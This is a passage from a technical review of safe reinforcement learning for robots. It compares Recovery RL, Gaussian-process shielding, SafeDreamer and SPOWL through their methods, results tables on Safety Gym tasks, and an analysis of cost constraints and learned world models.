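| Lifting a block out from among others | 20,000 (363) | 95%, 98% | Model-based |
| The same, with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 (896) | 55%, 27% | Model-based |
| Surgical robot, from images | 6,000 (649) | 0%, not tested | Model-free |

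On the basic block task, model-based recovery had the most successes and the fewest violations. With the moving arm, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best earlier method but was safer.

When a violation happens during recovery, the critic detected the danger but the robot failed to escape, perhaps because the detection came too late. Violations under the task policy are those where the critic missed the danger. On the basic block task, nearly all the violations happened during recovery, so a better recovery policy should help most there. With the moving arm, 73% of the violations in the model-based version happened under the task policy, and a better recovery policy cannot prevent those.

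The physical task used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Its only input was a small camera image. Recovery RL was compared only with Lagrangian relaxation and unconstrained SAC on this task, with three runs each. All of Recovery RL's violations happened under the task policy, so the weak point was the critic's detection of danger from images.

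### Model, recorded violations or two policies

The learned model can't account for most of the advantage, because the model-free version also beat the earlier methods on four of the six simulated tasks and on the robot. But the model seemed to matter on the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic. This is plausible because a plan combines risk estimates from several predicted states, while the model-free policy follows the critic's estimate for a single action.

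The model-based and model-free versions of Recovery RL used different risk settings on the block tasks, so some of the model-based version's advantage may come from intervening earlier. On the basic block task, the model-based version could switch to recovery up to six steps before a violation that was certain to occur, compared with four for the model-free version. On the task with the moving arm, the limits were eight and six steps. Both versions did well on the three navigation tasks without images, where their settings were identical.

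On the basic block task, Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on the recorded violations. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance far less. Performance held up with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, and fell sharply only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full set, it contained only about 18 violations.

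But four of the five earlier methods had the same recordings and the same pretrained critic, so access to the data does not explain why Recovery RL beat them. Recovery RL may have used the data better. Its recovery policy was also pretrained and could respond to the critic's risk estimates from the first step, whereas a penalty changes the robot's behaviour only after enough policy updates.

That leaves the split into two policies as the most likely cause. SQRL is the most useful comparison because it also had the pretrained critic and could reject a risky action before the robot took it. However, the replacement action had to come from the same task policy, and near a wall, a policy trained to head for the goal may offer few safe alternatives. SQRL also kept the penalty in the task policy's objective. Recovery RL has a separate source of safe actions and no penalty on the task policy, and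 the experiments don't show which of these differences matters more. In another test, Recovery RL rarely completed the task without relabelling actions, so the split works only if the task policy learns what its proposals lead to.

The violation counts exclude the staged violations used for pretraining. On the surgical robot, the pretraining recordings contained 649 violating steps. These violations were staged slowly and under supervision, and one set of recordings can serve several tasks, but someone still has to collect them. *MESA* (2021) reduces this work by adapting a safety critic trained on data from other environments.

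### A test without recorded violations

In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested Recovery RL on two simulated driving tasks without pretraining. Its critic learned from the car's own experience and did not influence the driving for the first fifth of training. In the first task, the car had to keep below 1.5 metres per second for up to 500 steps. In the second, it drove through dense traffic for up to 1,000 steps. Training lasted 500,000 steps for the first task and a million for the second, with five runs per method.

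| Method | Speed limit: return, cost | Traffic: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 624, 187 | 78%, 14.2 |
| Adjustable multiplier | 566, 7.3 | 74%, 9.2 |
| Fixed penalty on estimated excess cost | 685, 5.4 | 73%, 4.3 |

Recovery RL had about 26 times the safety cost of the multiplier method on the speed-limit task. In traffic, it had a slightly higher success rate and a higher cost, although the uncertainty ranges for the two costs overlap. Zhang and colleagues blame the higher costs on errors in the safety critic, and conclude that constrained optimisation with the right settings works better than recovery.

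These results fit the finding that pretraining is essential, but other changes probably hurt Recovery RL as well. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and the threshold to 0.1, so a violation certain to occur 229 steps later would trigger recovery. Under the original settings, it had to be within eight steps at most. Thananjeyan and colleagues had warned that a high γ makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

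Episodes also continued after a violation, but the critic's update still treated each violation as the end of the episode. A car far above the speed limit will still be above it at the next step whatever it does, so the critic's target is 1 for every action. A critic trained on these targets learns to score braking and accelerating the same, so the recovery policy doesn't learn from it to brake. This could explain much of the cost on the speed-limit task, where an unconstrained car was speeding almost all the time.

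### A Gaussian-process model that decides when to hand over

The switch can also work without a learned critic. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes a legged robot that switches to a recovery policy when it enters a predefined set of states, such as its body being too low or tilting too far. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a learned model to decide when to switch.

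Their method needs the designer to supply a backup controller and a region that the system never leaves if it starts inside and the controller is running. For a cart balancing a pole, the controller is a simple formula that pushes the cart to keep the pole upright, and the region contains positions and speeds from which this is sure to work.

A Gaussian process learns how the system moves. It predicts each next state as a bell curve, which widens where the system has little data. Every decision then has four steps:

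1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts the result of that action followed by *N* steps of the backup controller, where *N* is usually 20. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a rounded region of likely states.
3. If every ellipsoid avoids the forbidden states and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region, the system carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

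The system may therefore leave the backup controller's region as long as it can return. After each approved action, it already has a way back, much as each of Rosolia and Borrelli's plans leaves the car a way to finish.

Each check allows a small probability of failure, and the guarantee for an episode is based on the sum of these probabilities. If the probability is 0.0001 per step, an episode of 200 steps is safe with a probability of at least 98%, and one of 1,000 steps with at least 90%. Confirming a risk this low by simulation with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 runs without a violation. The ellipsoids avoid this sampling, which makes the method well suited to rare violations.

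The guarantee holds only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and its predictions follow a bell curve. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the second condition. On the obstacle tasks, the predictions failed their symmetry test at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. With 5,000 samples, such a test detects even slight asymmetry, so the practical effect may be small.

The researchers compared the method with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, both with a cost limit of 0.01, and with two other shielding methods, MPS and DMPS. MPS and DMPS also had a backup controller, but they used an exact model of the system and ran without random disturbances. The table gives results for five of the ten tasks, averaged over five runs at the end of training.

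| Task | Gaussian-process shield: return, safety probability | DMPS: return, safety probability | CPO: return, safety probability | PPO-Lagrangian: return, safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, moving at a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 65.1, 100% | 152.0, 98% | 171.0, 81% |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3, 100% | 81.2, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88% |
| Steering around an obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 20.2, 100% | 15.3, 94% | 34.2, 0% |
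| Driving under a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.8, 100% | 22.9, 97% | 22.9, 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

At the end of training, the Gaussian-process shield had no violations on any of the ten tasks, while CPO avoided violations on only two. The shield also learned more than ten times faster than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the basic cart-and-pole task, because its policy trains on short simulated runs inside the model. But safety could greatly reduce reward. On the first task in the table, the shield's return was about a fifth of CPO's.

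Most of the safety probably comes from the backup controller and its region, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did not have. MPS and DMPS had them and were also completely safe. The Gaussian process achieved the same result without the exact equations of motion. But a model has to be trained first, and Goodall and Belardinelli report some violations early in training, before its uncertainty estimates were accurate. Their learned policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, so the shield has to stay on afterward.

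The hopping robot shows how heavily shielding depends on the backup controller. That controller could guarantee balance only within a tiny region, so the shield rejected the learned policy's action at every step. The robot collected one point per step for staying upright and never learned to hop.

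## SafeDreamer: planning and training inside a learned world model

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) learns a world model from the robot's camera images, rewards and costs, then uses it to plan each action or to train a policy on simulated experience. It doesn't need the staged violations or backup controller that recovery policies and shields usually require. It adds Lagrange multipliers to the model and aims for a cost near zero instead of the usual 25. The method appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 and builds on several earlier attempts to combine constraints with learned models.

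### Earlier planners and world models

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a rule for constraints to the cross-entropy method. If enough samples meet the cost limit, the search continues from the highest-return samples among them. Otherwise, it continues from the lowest-cost samples, regardless of return. Wen and Topcu used the rule to search for policies, without a learned model.

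*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar rule to sequences of eight actions. Four or five neural networks predict how the robot will move, and a classifier trained on the robot's own experience predicts which states violate the safety constraint. The planner averages the reward over the networks but takes the highest cost any of them predicts.

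On the Point robot's level 1 Goal task, this planner converged after 10,000 steps (5,000 random, then 5,000 of training), while TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues describe the planner as 40 times more sample-efficient, but the step counts they report amount to a factor of 400. They give no convergence figure for CPO and say only that the model-free methods needed several orders of magnitude more steps. The planner received the coordinates of nearby objects instead of the benchmark's usual distance readings because coordinates are easier to predict. This change may explain part of the difference in sample efficiency.

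Liu and colleagues also ran a second planner that used the same networks and classifier but subtracted a large fixed penalty for predicted violations instead of rejecting unsafe plans. In the first 10,000 training steps on the same task, it had 184 violations and the rejecting planner had 16. On level 2, it had 746 and the rejecting planner had 231. Since both planners used the same model, the difference must come from how they enforced the constraint.

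*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns a world model from camera images and trains a policy on runs simulated in that model. LAMBDA draws five versions of the model that all fit the data and uses the highest return and the highest cost that any of them predicts, which makes the policy optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger. In the paper's tests, LAMBDA was the only method to meet the cost limit of 25 on all six Safety Gym tasks, after one or two million steps. During training, however, its cost rate averaged 0.036, above the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit.

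*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduces Safe SLAC, which uses its model only to compress images into a state that also predicts cost. It then trains a policy on stored real steps, using a method similar to SAC-Lagrangian, without planning or simulated runs. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on the level 1 Goal tasks, but needed about 40% more steps to match LAMBDA on the Point robot's level 2 Goal task.

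*Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two approaches. Its method, MBPPO-Lagrangian, trains PPO-Lagrangian on short runs simulated by an ensemble of networks. It was three to four times more sample-efficient than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian and had about 60% fewer hazard violations. If both figures cover the same period of training, the robot had fewer violations because it trained for fewer steps, even though each step was no safer.

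### What the world model learns

SafeDreamer's world model extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose method with no safety constraint. An encoder compresses each camera image into a code *z* of 48 variables, each with 48 possible values. A recurrent network keeps a memory *h* of earlier steps and predicts the next code from *h*, *z* and the robot's action. Together, *h* and *z* form the model state *s*, which other networks use to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and cost.

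After some training, the model can predict future steps without new images by using its own predicted codes as input. This produces an imagined run, a sequence of predicted states with a reward and a cost at each step.

The model trains on stored experience by minimising the following sum over the steps in a batch:

0.1 × D₁(z, ẑ) + 0.5 × D₂(z, ẑ) − ln P(image | s) − ln P(reward | s) − ln P(cost | s)

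Here ẑ is the model's prediction of the code before it receives the image, and *z* is the code it computes afterwards. D₁ and D₂ are the same KL divergence between the two, but D₁ adjusts the encoder to make its codes easier to predict, while D₂ adjusts the recurrent network to predict them better. Each of the last three terms is small when the model gave a high probability to what the robot observed.

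### Planning one action

The planning version of SafeDreamer chooses each action by the cross-entropy method, like SAVED, but handles cost differently:

1. From the current model state, the planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a bell curve. It can also add a few sequences from a policy trained only for reward.
2. The world model predicts the reward and cost along each sequence.
3. The planner scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode by dividing it by 15 and multiplying by the episode length. A sequence counts as safe if the result is below the cost limit.
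4. If there are enough safe sequences, the planner ranks them by return, including a critic's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. If there are too few, it ranks every sequence by predicted cost alone.
5. After six rounds of this search, the robot carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final curve.

On the image tasks, the cost limit was 2. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan counts as safe only if its total predicted cost is below 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03, so even a small predicted chance of a violation is enough to reject it. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the model may predict a tiny positive cost even in a safe state. With a limit of zero, the planner might never find a safe plan.

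If every sequence crosses a hazard, the rule in step 4 keeps the search going by moving the planner towards the sequences that spend the least time in it. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper, had already used this fallback with action sequences in a learned model.

Giving safety priority over reward can also leave a robot stuck. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested the constrained cross-entropy method on a navigation problem where the robot had to either leave its lane or cross a forbidden area to reach the goal. In all 20 runs of each version of the problem, the robot obeyed both constraints and never reached the goal. In a pushing task with a route that satisfied both constraints, the method did about as well as the one proposed in the paper.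 SafeDreamer's tasks are probably more like the pushing task, since a robot can usually drive around a hazard.

A hazard beyond the end of the plan does not affect its predicted cost. A second version of the planner therefore ranks safe plans by their return minus λ times an estimate of long-run cost. It computes the estimate backwards from the last step of the plan:

C_t = c_t + γ[(1 − κ)V(s_{t+1}) + κC_{t+1}]

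At the last step, C is the cost critic's estimate V. Here c_t is the predicted cost at step *t*, γ is 0.997 and κ is 0.95. A higher κ gives more weight to the costs predicted along the plan and less to the critic's earlier estimates. The multiplier λ follows a PID rule based on the cost of real episodes.

### Training a policy on imagined runs

The planner simulates 3,000 action sequences, in six rounds of 500, for every action the robot takes, which may be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly. The third version of SafeDreamer trains a policy in advance, so the robot does not have to search when it acts.

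Each training batch contains 64 stored sequences of 16 steps, which gives 1,024 starting states. The policy acts for 15 steps inside the world model from each starting state, so one batch produces 15,360 imagined steps without any risk to the robot. The policy update increases the predicted return plus a bonus for varied actions, minus a penalty Ψ for predicted cost.

The penalty comes from the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the usual one. Let Δ be the predicted cost minus the cost limit, and let μ be a positive number that never decreases during training. Then:

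- If λ + μΔ is at least 0, Ψ = λΔ + (μ/2)Δ², and the new multiplier is λ + μΔ.
- If λ + μΔ is negative, Ψ = −λ²/(2μ), and the new multiplier is 0.

LAMBDA uses the same penalty. It comes from adding a term to the ordinary Lagrangian that keeps the new multiplier close to the old one, λₖ:

J_R − λΔ + (λ − λₖ)² / (2μ)

For a given policy, this expression is smallest when λ equals λₖ + μΔ, or 0 if that sum is negative. Substituting this λ back in gives J_R − Ψ.

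The squared term makes the penalty respond immediately to the predicted cost. Suppose λ is 0.5, μ is 0.1 and the predicted cost is 4 above the limit. The slope of Ψ is λ + μΔ = 0.9, so each additional unit of cost counts as 0.9 units of lost reward in the current update. An ordinary Lagrangian would keep this weight at 0.5 until λ changed. If the predicted cost were 2 below the limit, the weight would be 0.3. The term μΔ works much like the proportional part of a PID controller.

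PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier according to measured costs, but SafeDreamer computes Δ from its model's predictions. The penalty can rise before the robot commits a real violation, but it falls if the model misses a hazard. Hogewind and colleagues had found that this kind of error kept Safe SLAC from learning safe policies, so they set its multiplier from real episodes. Huang and colleagues kept the predicted cost but summed the estimates over an imagined run instead of averaging them, which brought the final cost closer to zero.

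### Which parts are constraint-based and which need the model

| Version | Constraint-based part | What the world model provides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Rejection of plans above the cost limit | Predicted reward and cost of each plan |
| Planning with a multiplier | The same rejection, plus a weight on long-run cost | The same predictions, plus imagined runs to train the cost critic |
| Imagined training | Augmented Lagrangian penalty in the policy update | The experience on which the policy and critics train |

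A model-free method could also use the augmented Lagrangian, with real costs instead of predicted ones. But this kind of planning needs a model or a simulator, because it compares the results of actions the robot has not taken.

### Results from camera images

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Four used the Point robot (Goal, Push and Button at level 1, and Goal at level 2), and one used the Car robot (Goal at level 1). Each experiment consisted of five runs of two million steps. The version that trains its policy on imagined rollouts earned about the same reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less safety cost.

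The SafeDreamer paper reran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC with a cost limit of 2 instead of 25, since under the original limit these older methods would not have been trained to reduce cost as far. However, it kept LAMBDA's original starting values for the multiplier and penalty, which As et al. recommend retuning for new safety tasks. Some of the 94.3% may therefore reflect differences in tuning.

Comparing SafeDreamer with DreamerV3 is a better test of the constraint's effect, because DreamerV3 has the same kind of world model but ignores cost. On the Point robot's level 1 Goal and Push tasks, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward at nearly zero cost. The table gives results from two other image-based tasks, one with a cost for wheel skids and the other with a cost for hitting barriers and fences.

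| Task | DreamerV3: return, cost | SafeDreamer with imagined training: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car racing seen from above | 775.1, 580.1 | 763.1, 0.04 |
| Driving around a Formula One track | 32.2, 56.4 | 25.3, 0.43 |

The world model alone did not make the robot safe. The experiments give less evidence of how much the model contributed, because they included no matching test of SafeDreamer's constraint without the model.

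An average cost of "nearly zero" can also reflect a range of risks. In the racing task, each skidding step has a cost of 1, so an average of 0.04 means that at most 4% of episodes contained a skid. An average of 0.43 on the Formula One track could mean one violating step in 43% of episodes, or a few episodes with many violations. Huang and colleagues based each evaluation on ten episodes, too few to measure a violation rate of 1%.

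In MetaDrive, a driving simulator that combines camera images with other measurements, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests after four million steps, with an average safety cost of 2.2. PPO with a penalty built into its reward reached the destination 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer learned to wait when traffic was dense, but Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road. They also note that it has to be trained separately for each task.

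### Results from state measurements

On the level 1 Goal tasks with the Point and Car robots, SafeDreamer received a list of measurements instead of images. It earned more reward at a lower cost than the model-free methods and MBPPO-Lagrangian. The model-free methods reduced cost but struggled to earn reward from the limited data. MBPPO-Lagrangian's reward stopped rising once its cost was fairly low.

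On these two tasks, Huang and colleagues set SafeDreamer's cost limit to zero and the other methods' to 2. A limit of zero was possible because SafeDreamer calculated cost from its reconstructed measurements instead of using the learned cost predictor. As with SAVED, the model then mainly has to predict positions correctly. The results are therefore good evidence for planning with predicted measurements, but little evidence that a model can learn a rare cost from examples.

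### Planning and imagined training on Button and Push

Planning with the world model and training inside it have different strengths. On the Button task, where the robot has to avoid moving obstacles, the basic planner earned more reward than the version trained inside the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning helped because it predicted the obstacles' movements before each action.

On Push, the version trained in imagination did better. The robot did best by wedging its front end into a gap in the box and pushing quickly. The policy learned to do this, but both planners had trouble finding the technique. Huang and colleagues suspect that the plans were too short and too few. A planner has to find the whole technique among 3,000 short sequences, and it starts a new search for each action. A policy can improve the technique gradually over many batches.

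Push also shows a limit of learning from a camera. LAMBDA and Safe SLAC both failed to learn the task in their original tests, although they stayed within the cost limit. Yarden As and colleagues suspected that the box was hiding the goal. When they made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

On the level 2 Goal task, which has more obstacles, the planner with a multiplier was more cautious than the basic planner, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the former's cost critic. They report no clear overall winner among the three versions, so the choice seems to depend on whether the task needs quick predictions or a practised technique.

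### Model accuracy and safety

Huang and colleagues ran ablations that changed one part of SafeDreamer at a time. When they removed the image-reconstruction term from the world model's training, reward rose more slowly on the Point robot's level 1 Goal task and cost did not fall. On level 2, a larger code *z* reduced cost more. They conclude that the robot is safer when the world model predicts safety-related details more accurately.

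That explanation is likely, but the ablations support it only indirectly because they measured the robot's reward and cost, not how often the cost predictor missed a hazard. A larger code may also have helped the policy in other ways, such as by giving it a better record of where it had been.

Another ablation varied the cost limit. Lowering it brought cost closer to zero but tended to reduce reward, so a good world model did not remove the trade-off between reward and safety.

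### How rare costs affect the model

A world model can train on the same stored violation many times, which is an advantage when violations are rare. But most of the steps it trains on are still safe. If one step in 1,000 is a violation, a batch of 1,024 steps contains about one violation on average, and 36% of batches contain none.

A cost predictor could then ignore the image and output a 0.1% chance of violation for every state. Its average loss would be only about 0.008 per step, so even perfect predictions could not reduce the total loss by more than that. By comparison, a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 values. With a standard bell-curve model of image error, an error of 0.01 in each value would add about 0.6 to the loss. Training could therefore reduce the loss far more by improving the picture of the floor than by predicting violations.

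To correct this imbalance, Liu and colleagues stored safe and unsafe data separately and limited the ratio between them during training, while As and colleagues gave unsafe steps more weight in the cost predictor's loss. The most direct experimental evidence that the imbalance matters comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested such weights on both levels of the Goal task. They concluded only that a higher weight may help reduce cost, and they recommend tuning the weight for each environment.

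The extra weight may also work by making the predictor overestimate risk. If unsafe steps count 100 times as much, the best prediction for a state with a 0.1% risk becomes about 9%. The policy would then face a larger penalty and might become safer even if the predictor was no better at distinguishing dangerous states from safe ones. The ablations do not separate these two effects.

Image reconstruction may also cause the model to miss small hazards. A distant hazard that covers 16 of 4,096 pixels makes up 0.4% of the image, so the model can leave it out with little effect on the reconstruction loss. If the code omits the hazard, the cost predictor cannot account for it. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied hazard size.

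The ablation without reconstruction suggests that learning to reproduce images still helps on balance. One likely reason is that hazards appear in many images even when the robot never touches them. The model can use safe steps to learn what hazards look like and how they move across the camera's view, so it needs violations only to learn which contacts have a cost.

The short planning horizon is another problem. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so a plan of 15 actions covers only about 60 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the real simulator and no critics, and found that it struggled to stay safe on Button. They attribute this to the short horizon and the missing cost critic. The smaller search might also explain the failure, since this planner considered 150 sequences at a time instead of 500. Errors in a learned model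 cannot, because the planner used the real simulator.

LAMBDA provides weaker support for the same point. Yarden As and colleagues kept its world model but replaced its policy with the 2020 planner, which has no critics. Performance was much worse, but the main fault they describe is that the robot failed to find goals outside its view. The test therefore shows the value of looking further ahead more clearly for reward than for safety.

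Adding a cost critic does not fully solve the problem, because sparse costs make the critic hard to train. Huang and colleagues have it predict probabilities for a range of possible costs on a logarithmic scale, which makes training more stable than predicting a single number. But the critic learns from costs that the world model predicts in imagined runs. If the model predicts zero cost for a hazard, the critic will learn the same mistake.

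## SPOWL: both approaches compared after five million steps

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer mainly with other world models, and tested it against model-free methods on only two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) covers seven such tasks. It compares SafeDreamer with three model-free constrained methods and a new method, SPOWL, which combines a learned model, a constrained policy and a planner. All the robots received sensor readings instead of camera images and trained for five million steps.

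### Predicting outcomes without reconstructing observations

SPOWL's world model builds on *TD-MPC2* (2023), a general-purpose method with no safety constraint. SafeDreamer's model learns partly by reconstructing what the robot observed. TD-MPC2 skips the reconstruction and learns only what helps it predict the results of actions. In SPOWL, an encoder compresses the sensor readings into a state *z*. Other networks then use *z* and an action *a* to predict:

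- the next compressed state;
- the reward and cost of the current step;
- the future return Q(z, a) and the future cost Q_c(z, a), which are the two critics' estimates.

The training procedure checks a predicted state by encoding the robot's next real observation and measuring the distance between that encoding and the prediction, so the model never has to produce the observation itself.

The policy update maximizes predicted return plus a bonus for varied actions, minus the same augmented Lagrangian penalty that SafeDreamer uses. The cost critic's average estimate over stored experience has a limit of 0.1. This limit isn't directly comparable with a limit of 2 or 25 per episode, because the critic discounts costs at later steps.

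### Plans that have to beat the policy

SafeDreamer's planner rejects plans above a fixed cost limit. SPOWL's planner uses the policy as its standard instead. It looks three steps ahead, and each decision goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes some sequences of actions, and the planner draws others from a bell curve.
2. The world model predicts the return *J* and cost *J_c* of every sequence, including the critics' estimates of what happens after the third step:

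   J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

   J_c = c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + γ_c³ Q_c(z₃, a₃)

3. The planner averages *J* and *J_c* over the policy's own sequences. A sequence qualifies only if its return is at least the first average and its cost is at most the second.
4. The planner fits the bell curve to the qualifying sequences with the highest returns and searches again. If no sequence qualifies, it uses the policy's.
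5. The critics compare the first action of the finished plan with the action the policy would take. The robot carries out the planned action only if its Q is at least as high and its Q_c is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy.

Suppose the policy's sequences have an average predicted return of 8 and an average predicted cost of 0.6. A plan with a return of 9 and a cost of 0.4 qualifies. A plan with a return of 11 and a cost of 0.9 doesn't, because its cost is too high, and a plan with a return of 7 and a cost of 0.1 doesn't, because its return is too low. The planner therefore never gives up predicted reward for safety. That happens only in the policy's training, through the multiplier. If the policy's average cost later falls to 0.2, the plan with a cost of 0.4 no longer qualifies.

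This makes the constraint-based part of SPOWL more important than it first appears. While the policy is unsafe, the planner accepts unsafe plans that look no worse than the policy's own. The checks in steps 3 and 5 also rely on the same critics, so a hazard that the cost critic misses can pass both checks.

### Returns and costs on seven tasks

The table gives the return, the cost per episode and the cost rate for four of the seven tasks. The number after a method's name is its cost limit. CVPO is a model-free method that, like SAC-Lagrangian, reuses stored experience.

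| Method | Point Goal 1 | Point Button 1 | Car Goal 1 | Doggo Goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 26.9, 1.5, 0.0133 | 10.0, 5.4, 0.0269 | 31.3, 1.0, 0.0113 | 19.0, 0.3, 0.0286 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0, 10.3, 0.0160 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.0159 | 6.6, 0, 0.0127 | 1.1, 0, 0.0260 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 2 | 8.5, 13.5, 0.0222 | 0.2, 43.7, 0.0395 | 3.5, 7.5, 0.0214 | 0, 0, 0.0249 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 25 | 14.5, 19.7, 0.0361 | 3.7, 33.6, 0.0392 | 18.4, 30.5, 0.0345 | 0, 21.8, 0.0376 |
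| CPO, 25 | 19.2, 31.0, 0.0275 | 1.3, 22.8, 0.0336 | 21.6, 25.6, 0.0321 | 0, 0, 0.0224 |
| CVPO, 25 | 15.3, 22.9, 0.0296 | 10.1, 53.6, 0.0358 | 20.2, 34.8, 0.0283 | 0, 0, 0.0332 |
| TD-MPC2, no constraint | 27.5, 52.3, 0.0515 | 33.4, 103.3, 0.1219 | 34.8, 51.2, 0.0563 | 27.9, 72.6, 0.0659 |

SPOWL had the highest return of the constrained methods on six of the seven tasks. On Point Button, its return came within 0.1 of that of CVPO, which had ten times the cost. SPOWL's final cost was between 0.3 and 5.4 on every task.

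TD-MPC2 is the most informative baseline, because SPOWL adds its safety features to the same kind of model. On Point Goal 1, those features cut the cost from 52.3 to 1.5 and lowered the return by only 2%. The return fell much more on crowded tasks, by half on the level 2 Goal task and by 70% on Button, where some of the obstacles move.

The Doggo results also suggest that SPOWL's data efficiency comes mostly from its learned model and its reuse of stored experience. TD-MPC2, which has both but no safety features, learned to walk to the goals within five million steps, while none of the model-free methods earned any return. CVPO also reuses stored experience and still failed on Doggo. This is evidence that the learned model matters, though CVPO and TD-MPC2 differ in too many other ways to be sure.

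The model-free methods learned little or nothing on the Ant and Doggo tasks, although Latyshev and colleagues write that they learned successfully while SafeDreamer stagnated. In their results, all the model-free methods had a return of 0 on Doggo. On Ant, their returns ranged from 0 to 5.1, against 38.9 for SPOWL and 61.0 for TD-MPC2. PPO-Lagrangian and CVPO may have begun to learn the Ant task.

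### From cost rates to violations

Multiplying each cost rate by five million gives the total cost of training:

| Method | Point Goal 1 | Point Button 1 | Car Goal 1 | Doggo Goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 66,500 | 134,500 | 56,500 | 143,000 |
| SafeDreamer | 80,000 | 79,500 | 63,500 | 130,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 2 | 111,000 | 197,500 | 107,000 | 124,500 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 25 | 180,500 | 196,000 | 172,500 | 188,000 |
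| CPO, 25 | 137,500 | 168,000 | 160,500 | 112,000 |
| CVPO, 25 | 148,000 | 179,000 | 141,500 | 166,000 |
| TD-MPC2, no constraint | 257,500 | 609,500 | 281,500 | 329,500 |

Each unit is roughly one step in violation.

On Point Goal 1, SPOWL's final policy had a cost of only 1.5 per episode. If that policy had run for all 5,000 training episodes, the total would have been 7,500. The actual total was about 59,000 higher because the policy was still learning. After training, the robot would have to run for about 44,000 episodes to incur as much cost as it did during training. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate the constraint early in training, and say this is the main problem they are still working on.

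*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) describes the task as having eight hazards, each with a radius of 0.2 metres, in a square of 3 by 3 metres. The hazards would cover about 11% of the floor, so a robot that wandered evenly over the square would incur a cost of about 110 per episode. SPOWL's average cost over all of training was 13.3, so it avoided hazards fairly well for much of that time.

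PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 had 2.7 times SPOWL's total on this task. Part of that gap comes from the limit itself, which would permit 125,000 units over 5,000 episodes. The comparison is fairer with a limit of 2, where PPO-Lagrangian had 1.7 times SPOWL's total. At that limit, it also earned less than a third of SPOWL's return, and its final cost of 13.5 was well above the limit. On Button, the tighter limit did not reduce violations. Latyshev and colleagues conclude that lowering the limit is not enough to make PPO-Lagrangian safe.

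A low total can also mean that a robot has learned very little. CPO had the fewest violations on Doggo because its robot never learned to reach a goal. SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, but a lower return on all seven. On Button, SafeDreamer had about 40% fewer violations than SPOWL but almost no return.

### Fixed thresholds and short plans

To test the adaptive standard, Latyshev and colleagues replaced it with fixed cost thresholds and kept the same world model. They estimated the cost of a plan in two ways.

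The first way included the cost critic's estimate of costs after the end of the plan, with thresholds from 1 to 25. Low thresholds kept the robot from exploring, and it learned almost nothing. Higher ones led to a steep rise in violations. No single threshold worked throughout training because the critic's estimates changed. An untrained policy is unsafe, so the critic at first predicted high future costs and few plans met the threshold. Return began to rise only after the estimates fell below the threshold.

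The second way counted only the costs predicted within the three steps of the plan. Return rose faster, but partly because the early cost predictions were too low. When costs are sparse, a hazard can enter a three-step estimate too late for the robot to avoid it. The planner can compensate only by rejecting plans with even a very small predicted cost. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 1 would allow about 70 violations in 200 steps, since each three-step plan could contain one. They tried thresholds as low as 0.01 and found that values small enough to keep the robot safe also greatly reduced its reward.

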